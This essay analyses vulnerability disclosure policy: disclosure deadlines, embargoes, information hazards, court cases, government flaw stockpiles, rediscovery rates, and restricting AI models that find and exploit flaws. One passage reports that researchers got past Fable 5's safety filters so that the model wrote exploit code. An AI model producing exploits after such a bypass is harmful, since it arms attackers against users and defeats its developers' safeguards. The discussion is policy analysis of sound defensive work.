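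Anthropic leaves itself more room for judgement than Project Zero does. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress and asks for one. The target for flaws under active attack is seven days, with a possible seven more. If a maintainer hasn't answered after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It will agree on a separate schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure or in specifications that many programs rely on.

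None of this covers findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. The company did not say which deadline applies to these findings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

Flexibility makes a deadline less credible. When Anthropic announced the new periods, it still had not published some serious flaws that had passed its existing deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. A maintainer who has watched one deadline pass without consequence may doubt the next. But a volunteer who is two weeks from finishing a fix is better off with a finder who will wait.

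Two passages in the policy about patches are hard to reconcile. Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 or 45 days "or after a patch is released, whichever comes first", but it later says it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a vendor releases a patch on day 20, publication would come on day 20 under the first passage and on day 50 under the second. Anthropic most likely means that it would publish a summary on day 20 and the full technical details on day 50.

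That reading doesn't settle the harder case, in which the deadline arrives without a patch. Anthropic might publish everything, in which case a vendor who patches on day 29 would get 30 days of protection and one who patches on day 31 would get none. Or it might publish only a summary and keep the rest until 30 days after the patch, but then a slow vendor could delay the full account indefinitely.

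OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), by contrast, left disclosure timelines open-ended by default. The company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly. It kept the right to publish when it judges this to be in the public interest. But Google's decade of experience suggests that some vendors will put off repairs if they have no deadline. OpenAI itself seems unsure. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), it was asking maintainers, researchers and operators in October 2026 how long disclosure windows should run.

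Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from independent researchers and passes them to vendors, has long allowed vendors 120 days. After that it publishes a limited advisory with advice on reducing the risk. The linux-distros mailing list, which gives Linux distributors advance warning of flaws, allows an embargo of at most 14 days. The longer limit covers more work, because vendors must write the patch within the 120 days, whereas maintainers usually write to linux-distros when the patch is nearly ready and distributors need time only to package it.

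Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports to its own bug bounty that it receives from 1 December 2026 and rewards with $10,000 or more, but not until at least 30 days after the fix. As the vendor, Google starts the clock at its own fix, whereas Project Zero, as the finder, starts it at the report and has just stopped waiting for users to install patches.

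### One flaw under different rules

Suppose a finder reports a serious flaw on day 0 and the vendor releases a patch on day 47. Nobody has used the flaw to attack users, the vendor responds to messages, and nobody agrees to publish early.

| Rule | Details become public | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2014–2019 | Day 47 | Same day |
| Project Zero, Full 90 (2020, and again from November 2026) | Day 90 | 43 days after |
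| Project Zero, 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 77 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Day 60 | 13 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) | Day 30 | 17 days before |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Day 92 for full details | 45 days after |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension; full details possibly not until day 77 | 17 or 3 days before; possibly 30 days after |
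| CERT/CC | Day 45 | 2 days before |
| Zero Day Initiative | Day 47, with the vendor's advisory; the 120-day limit never applies | Same day |
| linux-distros | At most 14 days after someone tells the list | Same day, if the maintainers tell the list on day 33 or later and publish with the patch |
| OpenAI | No set date | Unknown |

Project Zero's present rule gives this vendor 13 more days before publication than the rule it replaced. Both rules give the same publication date for a patch on day 60. The change of November 2026 gives vendors more time if they patch before then and less if they patch after. For a patch on day 83, publication moves from day 113 to day 90. Vendors who patch quickly will be worse off under the new policy only when the deadline drops.

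Even Google can need more than 60 days to patch a flaw. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a set of flaws in the Pixel 10 phone that Project Zero reported to the Android team in November 2025. The Android team patched them 71 days later, within the 90-day deadline. A 60-day deadline would have made the details public 11 days before the patch, and a 30-day deadline 41 days before. The patch took that long even though both teams work for Google and Project Zero had shown how an attacker could take over the phone without the owner touching it.

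### Whether severity should set the date

Anthropic sets vendors a shorter deadline for serious flaws, while Project Zero sets the same deadline for all flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much a flaw harms users but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably decide not to fix a minor flaw, but attackers can still find it.

The severity of a flaw doesn't change the best date to publish it, because a more dangerous flaw increases the expected harm from delay and from early publication by the same factor. Let S be the harm a successful attack would do. The expected harm from keeping the flaw secret for one more day is S multiplied by the chance that an attacker finds and uses it that day. The expected harm from publishing a day before the patch is S multiplied by the added chance of an attack.

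The arithmetic wrongly assumes that attackers search all code equally. They look hardest at code they can reach from the internet, where serious flaws are most valuable, so someone else may well be more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. The arithmetic also considers each flaw separately, but a maintainer with twenty reports has to choose which to fix first. Shorter deadlines for serious flaws move them to the front of the queue, which may be the best argument for Anthropic's approach when a project is overloaded.

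But ratings also lead to disputes. Anthropic says it will generally accept the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer who calls a flaw moderate gains 15 days. This would change the outcome in the example above, because a 45-day deadline with the 14-day extension runs until day 59, well after the patch. Project Zero says it only publishes reports of substantial severity, so it has less need to distinguish between severity levels than Anthropic, whose models may find a much wider range of flaws.

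### What vendors say against short deadlines

Before changing its disclosure policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried mainly that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose users to unpatched flaws while vendors were still improving their procedures. Silvanovich agreed that delay still does some good in the short term, so the policy shortens the deadline in steps over more than a year.

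Vendors also warned that a strict deadline makes them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more dangerous ones that others reported without a deadline. Project Zero has known about this for years, and used to answer that if every researcher set a deadline, vendors would have to prioritise by impact. That would remove the favouritism, but a vendor with too many reports would still miss some deadlines, and not necessarily those for the least harmful flaws.

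Another worry was that vendors who can't meet a deadline will stop trying. A company that needs 70 days has a reason to hurry if the limit is 60, but if the limit is 30 it may decide that publication is inevitable and work at its usual pace. Silvanovich hopes that a "challenging but realistic" schedule avoids this. Whether the schedule is realistic depends partly on how vendors release updates. If a company releases fixes every four weeks, the last scheduled release before a deadline comes, on average, 14 days before it. A 90-day deadline therefore gives the company about 76 days and a 30-day deadline about 16, a cut of nearly four fifths. Such a company will have to release more fixes outside its schedule, and with the grace period gone, a patch two days late will cause the same quarrel as in January 2015.

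Short deadlines could also produce worse patches. Willis raised this danger in 2020, when he made thorough repair one of three goals and gave vendors the full 90 days to look for a flaw's cause and similar mistakes nearby. Silvanovich's three goals in 2026 are faster repair, a shorter patch gap and a rule that both sides can automate. She doesn't list thoroughness, and says little about the quality of patches finished in 30 days.

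The sharpest public criticism concerned volunteer maintainers. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, predicted that they would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteers had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. This answers the criticism well for Project Zero's own reports, which are reproducible and often come with help from the team, but it is weaker evidence about a maintainer who receives dozens of poorer reports from other people in the same month.

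Silvanovich makes fewer promises about hardware. She advises vendors to plan how to protect users without a patch, since attackers may find a flaw before any researcher does. But she says the team will continue to make rare exceptions, such as those for Spectre and Meltdown.

### Many vendors, one embargo

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory. Meltdown and Spectre used these traces to work out secrets, such as passwords, from memory that a program had no permission to read. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and Meltdown affected mostly Intel's. Nobody could replace all those chips, so processor makers, operating system and browser developers, and cloud providers each had to change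 their own systems, and some of the changes depended on one another.

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws on 1 June 2017. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 30 August, when much of the work was unfinished. Google waited, and the companies agreed to publish together on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers had to prepare their changes partly in public, and observers noticed an unusually rushed change to how the system protects its memory, one that would slow many computers down. An AMD engineer revealed more in a public note explaining why his company's processors didn't need the change. After press reports in the first days of January, Google published on 3 January, six days early. The embargo lasted 216 days, the longest of the ten extensions that Project Zero listed among 2,103 cases up to July 2025.

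Secrecy on this scale caused problems besides the embargo's early end. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did, because the companies had not told it. Its first notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed the advice to installing updates. Smaller cloud companies had to start work on the day of publication, while their largest competitors had been preparing for months. Other research groups also found both Meltdown and Spectre independently of Horn within the same year. So even in 2017, with flaws this obscure, companies could not assume during a long embargo that nobody else was looking.

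Still, an earlier date would have been hard to defend. Publication in August would have revealed a flaw in most of the world's computers to every attacker before the main protections were ready. Pressure on one vendor also would not have helped where it was waiting for another, because a deadline works best when the party under pressure can end the delay by itself.

For a library like Foldaway, maintainers can avoid much of the risk of a leak by telling distributors about a flaw only shortly before the release. Suppose the distributors have 30 security staff between them. By telling them on 20 April, a week before the release, the maintainers created 30 × 7 = 210 person-days on which somebody could leak the secret. Telling them on 4 March would have created 30 × 54 = 1,620. The list's 14-day limit also keeps this period short. Late notice works only because the distributors have little to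 do. In 2017, operating system makers needed months for their own repairs, so the chip makers had to tell many people early.

OpenAI proposed a procedure for such cases in October 2026, after a two-month effort to repair flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Maintainers and a few partners would first confirm the flaw and test a fix. They would then tell organisations that can protect many users, such as distributors and hosting companies, followed by governments and later a wider circle of operators. After the patch came out, they would publish guidance and help people install it. OpenAI would choose recipients by their ability to protect others, the time they need and whether they can keep a secret, but the maintainers would make the final decision. Some recipients would get only signs of an attack to look for, while others would get a working proof of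 concept.

Help Net Security also reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, independently found one of the PHP flaws. Calif had used one of OpenAI's models. A staged embargo gives an attacker with a similar model time to find the flaw too. OpenAI would therefore reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, a public patch revealed it or repairs stalled.

Project Zero's early notices avoid the problem of choosing recipients, because anyone can read them. For Foldaway, such a notice might be enough. Operating system makers in 2017 could not have acted on a notice that named only a processor and a date, because they needed to know how the attack worked to begin work on a fix.

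## The case for keeping details restricted

Project Zero now publishes on a fixed day whether or not users have installed a patch. That matters little for a browser that updates itself overnight, but a car or an infusion pump may stay vulnerable for years. Some people therefore argue that finders should keep the details private until the devices are repaired, or permanently.

A finder who withholds the details of a flaw can still publish them later but cannot take them back once they are out. This is a reason to wait when nobody knows how many attackers have the flaw. However, harm done during the wait is just as permanent. If somebody is already using the Foldaway flaw, the hospital may lose its patient records while the finder waits.

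Supporters of secrecy also argue that attackers looking for a new method have every reason to study a published technical account, while most users never read an advisory. Those users depend on automatic updates or on an administrator, who, as Culp argued, doesn't need exploit details to install a patch. But some defenders evidently do use the details. In research published by the London School of Economics, attacks started sooner after full disclosure but also ended sooner.

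The length of time details need to stay secret depends on how quickly vulnerable products are fixed or go out of use. Suppose a car maker stops fitting a weak lock today, and the cars that have it are scrapped at an even rate over 15 years. After a delay of t years, a fraction (1 − t/15)² of the exposure, measured in car-years, remains. A two-year delay avoids only 25% of it, and avoiding 90% would take just over ten years. A browser maker whose updates reach nearly everyone in a month can get similar protection by keeping the details secret for a month.

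### When secrecy works

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire asks when secrecy protects a system. He starts with two slogans that seem to contradict each other, the cryptographers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships". Swire's answer depends on how much attackers learn from a disclosure that they would not otherwise have seen, and how much it helps defenders learn of the weakness or repair it.

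| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | "Public domain": publishing changes little | "Open source": publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | "Military": keep it secret | "Information sharing": weigh the two effects, or tell only selected defenders |

Swire thinks armies and programmers disagree about secrecy partly because they face different attacks. A hidden trap works well against the first soldiers to reach it, but less well once others hear about it. Hackers can attack a firewall, a mass-market program or an encryption method easily and repeatedly, and they learn from each attempt. An army can also identify its own people and order them to adopt a new defence. When a product has many users whom nobody can identify or command, publication may be the only way to reach them.

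Dave Aitel, a security researcher, thought Swire still left too much room for secrecy. In an exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Aitel (2004) argued that an attacker with one copy of a program can run it as often as needed. Swire replied that an attacker may not have continuous access to a program on someone else's computer. So secrecy is more likely to protect an online service, whose operator can notice and block repeated attempts, than a program people install at home.

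An attacker can crash a browser a million times on a spare computer without anyone noticing, so the vendor cannot count on a flaw staying secret. But the vendor can send a fix to nearly all users without explaining it. This favours a private report and a short embargo. Once users have the update, the details help few attackers and can teach other programmers to avoid the same mistake.

Secrecy protects a car lock less than it might seem to, because a thief can buy the same lock and practise at home. Only the key differs from car to car, and nobody proposes to publish that. Slow repairs do favour secrecy. If replacing the lock means a visit to a garage, many owners will never go, and a published method will remain useful for years. Owners who know which models are affected can still fit a steering-wheel lock. Swire's model therefore suggests the same compromise as for the infusion pumps, which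 is to publish a warning but withhold the method unless thieves already have it.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The risk may come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea, if a capable reader can work out the rest. It may also come from drawing attention to something already public, because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and gains from learning which are most promising.

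Exploit code is a data hazard because it contains the details needed for an attack. News that someone can open a lock without its key is an idea hazard, since it spreads the idea without the details. Hobbs's lock-picking demonstrations created an attention hazard by drawing attention to a method that was already in print. Willy Tarreau trims the notes on Linux security fixes to avoid drawing attention to the flaws in the same way.

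Extra attention does little harm in the browser's case, because skilled attackers already study browsers closely and the data lose most of their value when the update arrives. But the data about the car lock stay useful until the last car with that lock is scrapped. A newspaper story could also interest thieves who had never thought about a car's electronics, though it would warn owners.

Even the advisory and the patch for Foldaway are information hazards by Bostrom's definition, so calling something an information hazard isn't enough to decide whether to publish it. Someone still has to weigh the harm against the benefit, which Bostrom explicitly did not attempt. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the information is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller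 after the British government tried to ban it.

### Two court cases

In 2008, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the secret encryption in the MIFARE Classic, a chip made by NXP. Dutch and London transport cards and many building passes used the chip. Its design had relied partly on secrecy since the 1990s, although anyone could buy a card and experiment on it. The researchers warned NXP in March and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication.

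The court refused on 18 July. It weighed the possible harm to NXP and its customers against freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, and gave weight to the public's interest in learning of serious weaknesses in the chip. It also considered the care the university had taken. In the court's view, any damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from describing the flaw. That is a good argument about who was to blame, but it doesn't help a building manager who has to replace a thousand door readers.

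Five years later, an English judge reached the opposite result. Flavio Garcia, one of the MIFARE researchers, and two colleagues had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, an electronic system that stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. Volkswagen sued to stop them publishing the details, and Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction on 25 June 2013, as The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) reports.

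Much depended on the source of the secret algorithm, which the researchers had extracted from a car-key program sold online. English law generally lets people take a product apart to learn how it works, but Birss thought the program's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, he found that the confidential information most likely belonged to Thales, the company that created the algorithm, but that Volkswagen also had a legitimate interest in the claim.

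Birss accepted that academic free speech had great value, but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. The researchers had rejected a version of the paper without the algorithm. After negotiations, they published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed. If the cars went out of use at the rate assumed above, about three quarters of the exposure was still to come. Even with the injunction in place, a criminal could have obtained the algorithm by buying and studying the key program.

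Neither decision established a general rule for security research, because both judges ruled before a full trial and on different facts about how the researchers had obtained their information. The court in NXP's case emphasised who had created the weakness, while Birss emphasised how the researchers had learned the secret and what thieves might do with it.

### What governments do with undisclosed flaws

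Governments sometimes keep flaws secret so they can use them. An intelligence agency may need an unpatched flaw to read the messages on a suspect's phone, but the same flaw endangers everyone else who has that model.

The United States government weighs these interests through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, a board of government agencies considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or police work. The rules generally favour telling the vendor and require the board to reconsider withheld flaws every year. They exempt some flaws that agencies obtained under confidentiality agreements. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, but did not say how many it still held.

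Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 require vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a patch exists. People who find flaws generally may not publish them before the patch, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. Later that year, an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, to its maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Critics suspect that Chinese intelligence services can use these reports, as well as flaws shown at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest.

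The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy, this requirement took effect on 11 September 2026, and manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours. They must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A leak of these reports would do less harm than a leak from the Chinese ministry, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw and the early reports need not contain an exploit.

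Any collection of unpatched flaws is worth stealing. In 2015 Mozilla announced that an intruder had read restricted reports in its bug tracker and had probably used one to attack users of its Firefox browser. Two years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but the WannaCry worm then used the exploit to disrupt unpatched computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

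Governments can reduce this danger by collecting fewer details and deleting them once the flaws are fixed. But an organisation that coordinates repairs across many vendors has to hold some details in one place. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which raises the same problem.

### Restricting the tool

An embargo covers one flaw at a time, which does little good if anyone can use an AI model to find the next one. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would instead restrict access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old. The model could also write exploits for many of the flaws without human help.

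Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own products and open-source code for security flaws. Anthropic had no plans for a general release, because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous uses.

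Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues modelled the value of such a head start in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). In their model, a defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch. An attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each attempt takes a week, so a step with probability p of success takes 1/p weeks on average. With their estimates for Mythos Preview, the average times are:

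- attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks
- defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

If both sides have the newer AI model, the attacker is usually ready first. An attacker limited to the previous one, Claude Opus 4.6, needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks, by which time the average defender has released the patch. The full mathematical model also includes the time users take to install patches and the cost of delaying the AI model's release. The recommended period of exclusive access for defenders is then about 168 days when there are two flaws to repair, and half that when there is only one.

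These numbers are weak evidence for any particular length of head start. A language model playing five security experts estimated the probabilities from test results. The researchers also chose a penalty for delay from the range that made the best head start longer than zero but shorter than the whole period. And they assumed that attackers could not get a comparable model elsewhere during the head start. The calculation does show why the same tool may not help attackers and defenders equally, since defenders have more steps to complete.

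Glasswing's confidentiality terms at first limited what partners could share. In May, Anthropic began letting them share findings and advice with regulators, the public and security teams at other companies, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*. Representative Josh Gottheimer had objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic replied that the partners had originally asked for the terms, and that it changed them as the programme matured.

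### The June export order

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Anthropic shut off both versions three days later.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled the models for everyone. The Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, confirms the order. The order required a licence to export the models or release them to foreign nationals, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*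 explains, but it did not forbid Americans to use them.

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models, including some of its own less capable ones, and that all could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little extra help. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted to put the product back on sale, and the administration said the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

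Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

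The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in particular countries but applied to foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also unclear whether answering someone's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to.

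The order exposed a weakness in restricting tools. Access to a restricted tool can be withdrawn, which is useful if an attacker obtains it, but defenders who rely on the tool can lose it just as suddenly. A published advisory remains available to them. Axios reported that the loss of the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

### Wider access in August

On 21 August, Anthropic offered more defenders the results of Mythos 5's work without letting them instruct the model freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely if users can receive only a specific output, such as a suggested patch or a security alert. Business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Partners would build the model into existing security products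 in a similar way.

This prevents a user from directly asking for an exploit, but a suggested patch still reveals where a flaw is. When a company scans its private code, only the company learns this, but anyone can have a copy of a library like Foldaway, so the protection there depends on how well Anthropic detects customers who scan other people's software to attack it. On 6 October Anthropic went further and introduced three levels of access for approved security professionals, including access to a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

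### Who benefits, and for how long

Restricting a tool gives the organisations allowed to use it an advantage over everyone else. A large software company in Glasswing could repair its products before a smaller competitor knew what the model could find. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's model, distinguishes secrecy that protects a system from secrecy that helps a company compete. The two can look identical from outside, but one test is whether the secrecy ends once users have the repair. By then the security reason has mostly gone, while the commercial one may remain.

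Anthropic replies that its first partners maintain software that billions of people depend on, so their repairs also protect many others. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million of free use. *Policy Pulse* reports that by June it had expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. These measures spread the benefit, but Anthropic still decides who receives it, sometimes with the government.

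The company's claims are also hard for outsiders to check. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but that publishing most of the details would endanger users. It instead offered totals, examples and results from outside testers, and had published hashes of some secret findings so people could check them later. Security firms working with Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as serious ones. The check was useful, but it covered a selection of findings that the public could not see.

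Anthropic also knew of a growing number of unpatched flaws. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, and it had another 827 to report. That left up to 1,282 serious flaws without a known patch. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Slower reporting would give them that time, but would leave more flaws known to Anthropic and not to the people who could fix them.

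Critics also ask what restriction achieves if attackers will soon have similar models. Anthropic agrees that they probably will. In June it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, according to *Policy Pulse*, and Tech Brew reported that OpenAI and Mistral were already offering alternatives to organisations without access to Mythos. Anthropic argues that defenders should use the time they have. A temporary advantage can be worthwhile, depending on how many flaws defenders repair before it ends.

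Companies can repair their own code quickly. Customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though this figure includes minor flaws, unlike the 75 open-source patches. Volunteer maintainers usually take longer. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help these maintainers. The credits pay for the use of its models, which can draft patches, but Anthropic had said the shortage was of people to check reports and to design and deploy repairs.

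## How long a flaw stays secret

Attackers may find a secret flaw themselves, learn about it from a leak, or work it out from the patch. Researchers have measured rediscovery since the early 2000s but have far less data on leaks. Language models have recently made patches much easier to read.

### Counting flaws that two people found

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2004) argued that rediscovery is too rare to matter. If a product has almost endless flaws, an attacker will seldom find the same one as an honest researcher. Reports and patches then mostly tell attackers about flaws they would have missed. Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002 and estimated that a flaw's half-life, the time people take to find half of a group of flaws, was at best about two and a half years.

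That half-life still means people find about 24% of the remaining flaws each year. The true rate for all flaws is probably lower, since the database contained only flaws that somebody eventually found.

Ozment objected in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) that dates in Rescorla's database could be wrong by several months. He looked for rediscovery directly in Microsoft's security bulletins, which credit the people who report flaws. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Ozment checked that the finders were independent by reading their public reports or writing to them.

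His method could detect a second finder only if that person reported the flaw before Microsoft patched it and Microsoft recorded the report. Most patches seemed to take less than three months, but the 14 rediscovered flaws had a median of about 110 days between first report and patch, as one would expect if a longer wait gives others more time to find a flaw.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a much larger collection of flaws from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. In July, the researchers reported that at least two parties had independently discovered 15% to 20% of the flaws within a year. People still quote that range, but the researchers corrected it in October because they had counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated by itself and others that one person had submitted twice.

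In the corrected data, Herr and colleagues found duplicate discoveries for 340 of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate of 3.5% is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws and is almost certainly too low. For example, OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two groups that found its Heartbleed flaw within days of each other.

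The sample also leaves out less serious flaws, which people seem to rediscover more often. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, told the researchers that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most serious of its five categories, 28.1% for the second and 25.8% for the third.

All these counts are too low in one respect, because they leave out attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. They may also be too high in another, because honest researchers and attackers look for somewhat different things. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues) compared the flaws that outside researchers reported in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, with those that attackers used, and found that the types differed significantly. Two bug bounty hunters may therefore be more likely to find the same flaw than a bug bounty hunter and a spy.

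### Why RAND's figure is lower

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published by the research organisation RAND, gives a much lower estimate, with outsiders discovering and disclosing about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year and less than 1% in 90 days. Ablon and Bogart used data on more than 200 exploits from a company they call BUSBY, whose researchers find flaws and write exploits for them. Earlier studies had relied on invented data or on flaws submitted to bug bounties, according to The Intercept (2017).

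The choice of flaws partly explains the difference from *Taking Stock*. BUSBY's researchers selected flaws that they could turn into reliable exploits, while anybody can report a shallow flaw in Chrome. The two studies also define rediscovery differently. *Taking Stock* counts a second report to the vendor before the patch, whereas RAND counts public disclosure by somebody outside BUSBY. Under RAND's definition, if two governments hold the same exploit and neither reveals it, the flaw counts as undiscovered.

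The choice of statistic may matter just as much. RAND's 5.7% is the median of the shares of the stockpile that became public each year. RAND also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, assuming a constant chance of discovery. That corresponds to a yearly rate of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, which is more than twice the median and close to the figure for Firefox. The two RAND estimates are based on somewhat different sets of exploits, but using a median could explain much of the apparent disagreement between the 2017 studies.

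The 90-day figure is even more misleading, because more periods contain no discoveries as they get shorter, which lowers the median. RAND's median for 30-day periods was zero, even though some of the exploits did become public.

### From a yearly rate to an embargo

An embargo rarely lasts exactly a year, so a yearly rate needs converting. Let p be the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within a year and T the length of the embargo in days. If the chance is the same every day, the flaw escapes rediscovery throughout the embargo with probability (1 − p)^(T/365). The chance of rediscovery is therefore

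P = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/365).

| Yearly rate p | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median) | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 13.5% (from RAND's average life) | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 20% (top of the range first reported in *Taking Stock*) | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| 94% | 21% | 50% |

For Foldaway, the risk of rediscovery in the 54 days between the private report and the patch is 0.9% at RAND's median rate and 3.2% at a yearly rate of 20%. A 90-day embargo would have an even chance of failing through rediscovery only if people rediscovered about 94% of flaws within a year. On these figures, finders can safely give vendors three months to patch.

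But the formula assumes that the chance of rediscovery stays constant, and it doesn't if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose 10 of 100 flaws are easy, and each month people rediscover half of the easy ones that remain. The other 90 are hard, and each has a 0.2% chance of being rediscovered in any month. After a year, people have rediscovered about 12 of the 100. From that total, the formula gives about three rediscoveries in the first 90 days, but the actual number in this example is about nine, nearly all of them easy flaws.

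Chrome and Android show this pattern. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

| | Rediscovered within a year | Within three months, by the formula | Within three months, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 10.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

But the measured curves probably flatten too early. People rarely report a flaw again once the vendor has patched it, so few flaws in the data had a full year to attract a duplicate report. Atefi and colleagues found that vendors took about 81 days on average to patch a reported flaw in Chromium's stable releases, the versions most people use, and that people rediscovered 8.6% of those flaws. If rediscovery continued at 8.6% every 81 days, the yearly rate would be about a third. This estimate is crude because repair times vary widely, but it suggests that the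 usual yearly figures understate how many flaws people would find again if vendors left them unpatched.

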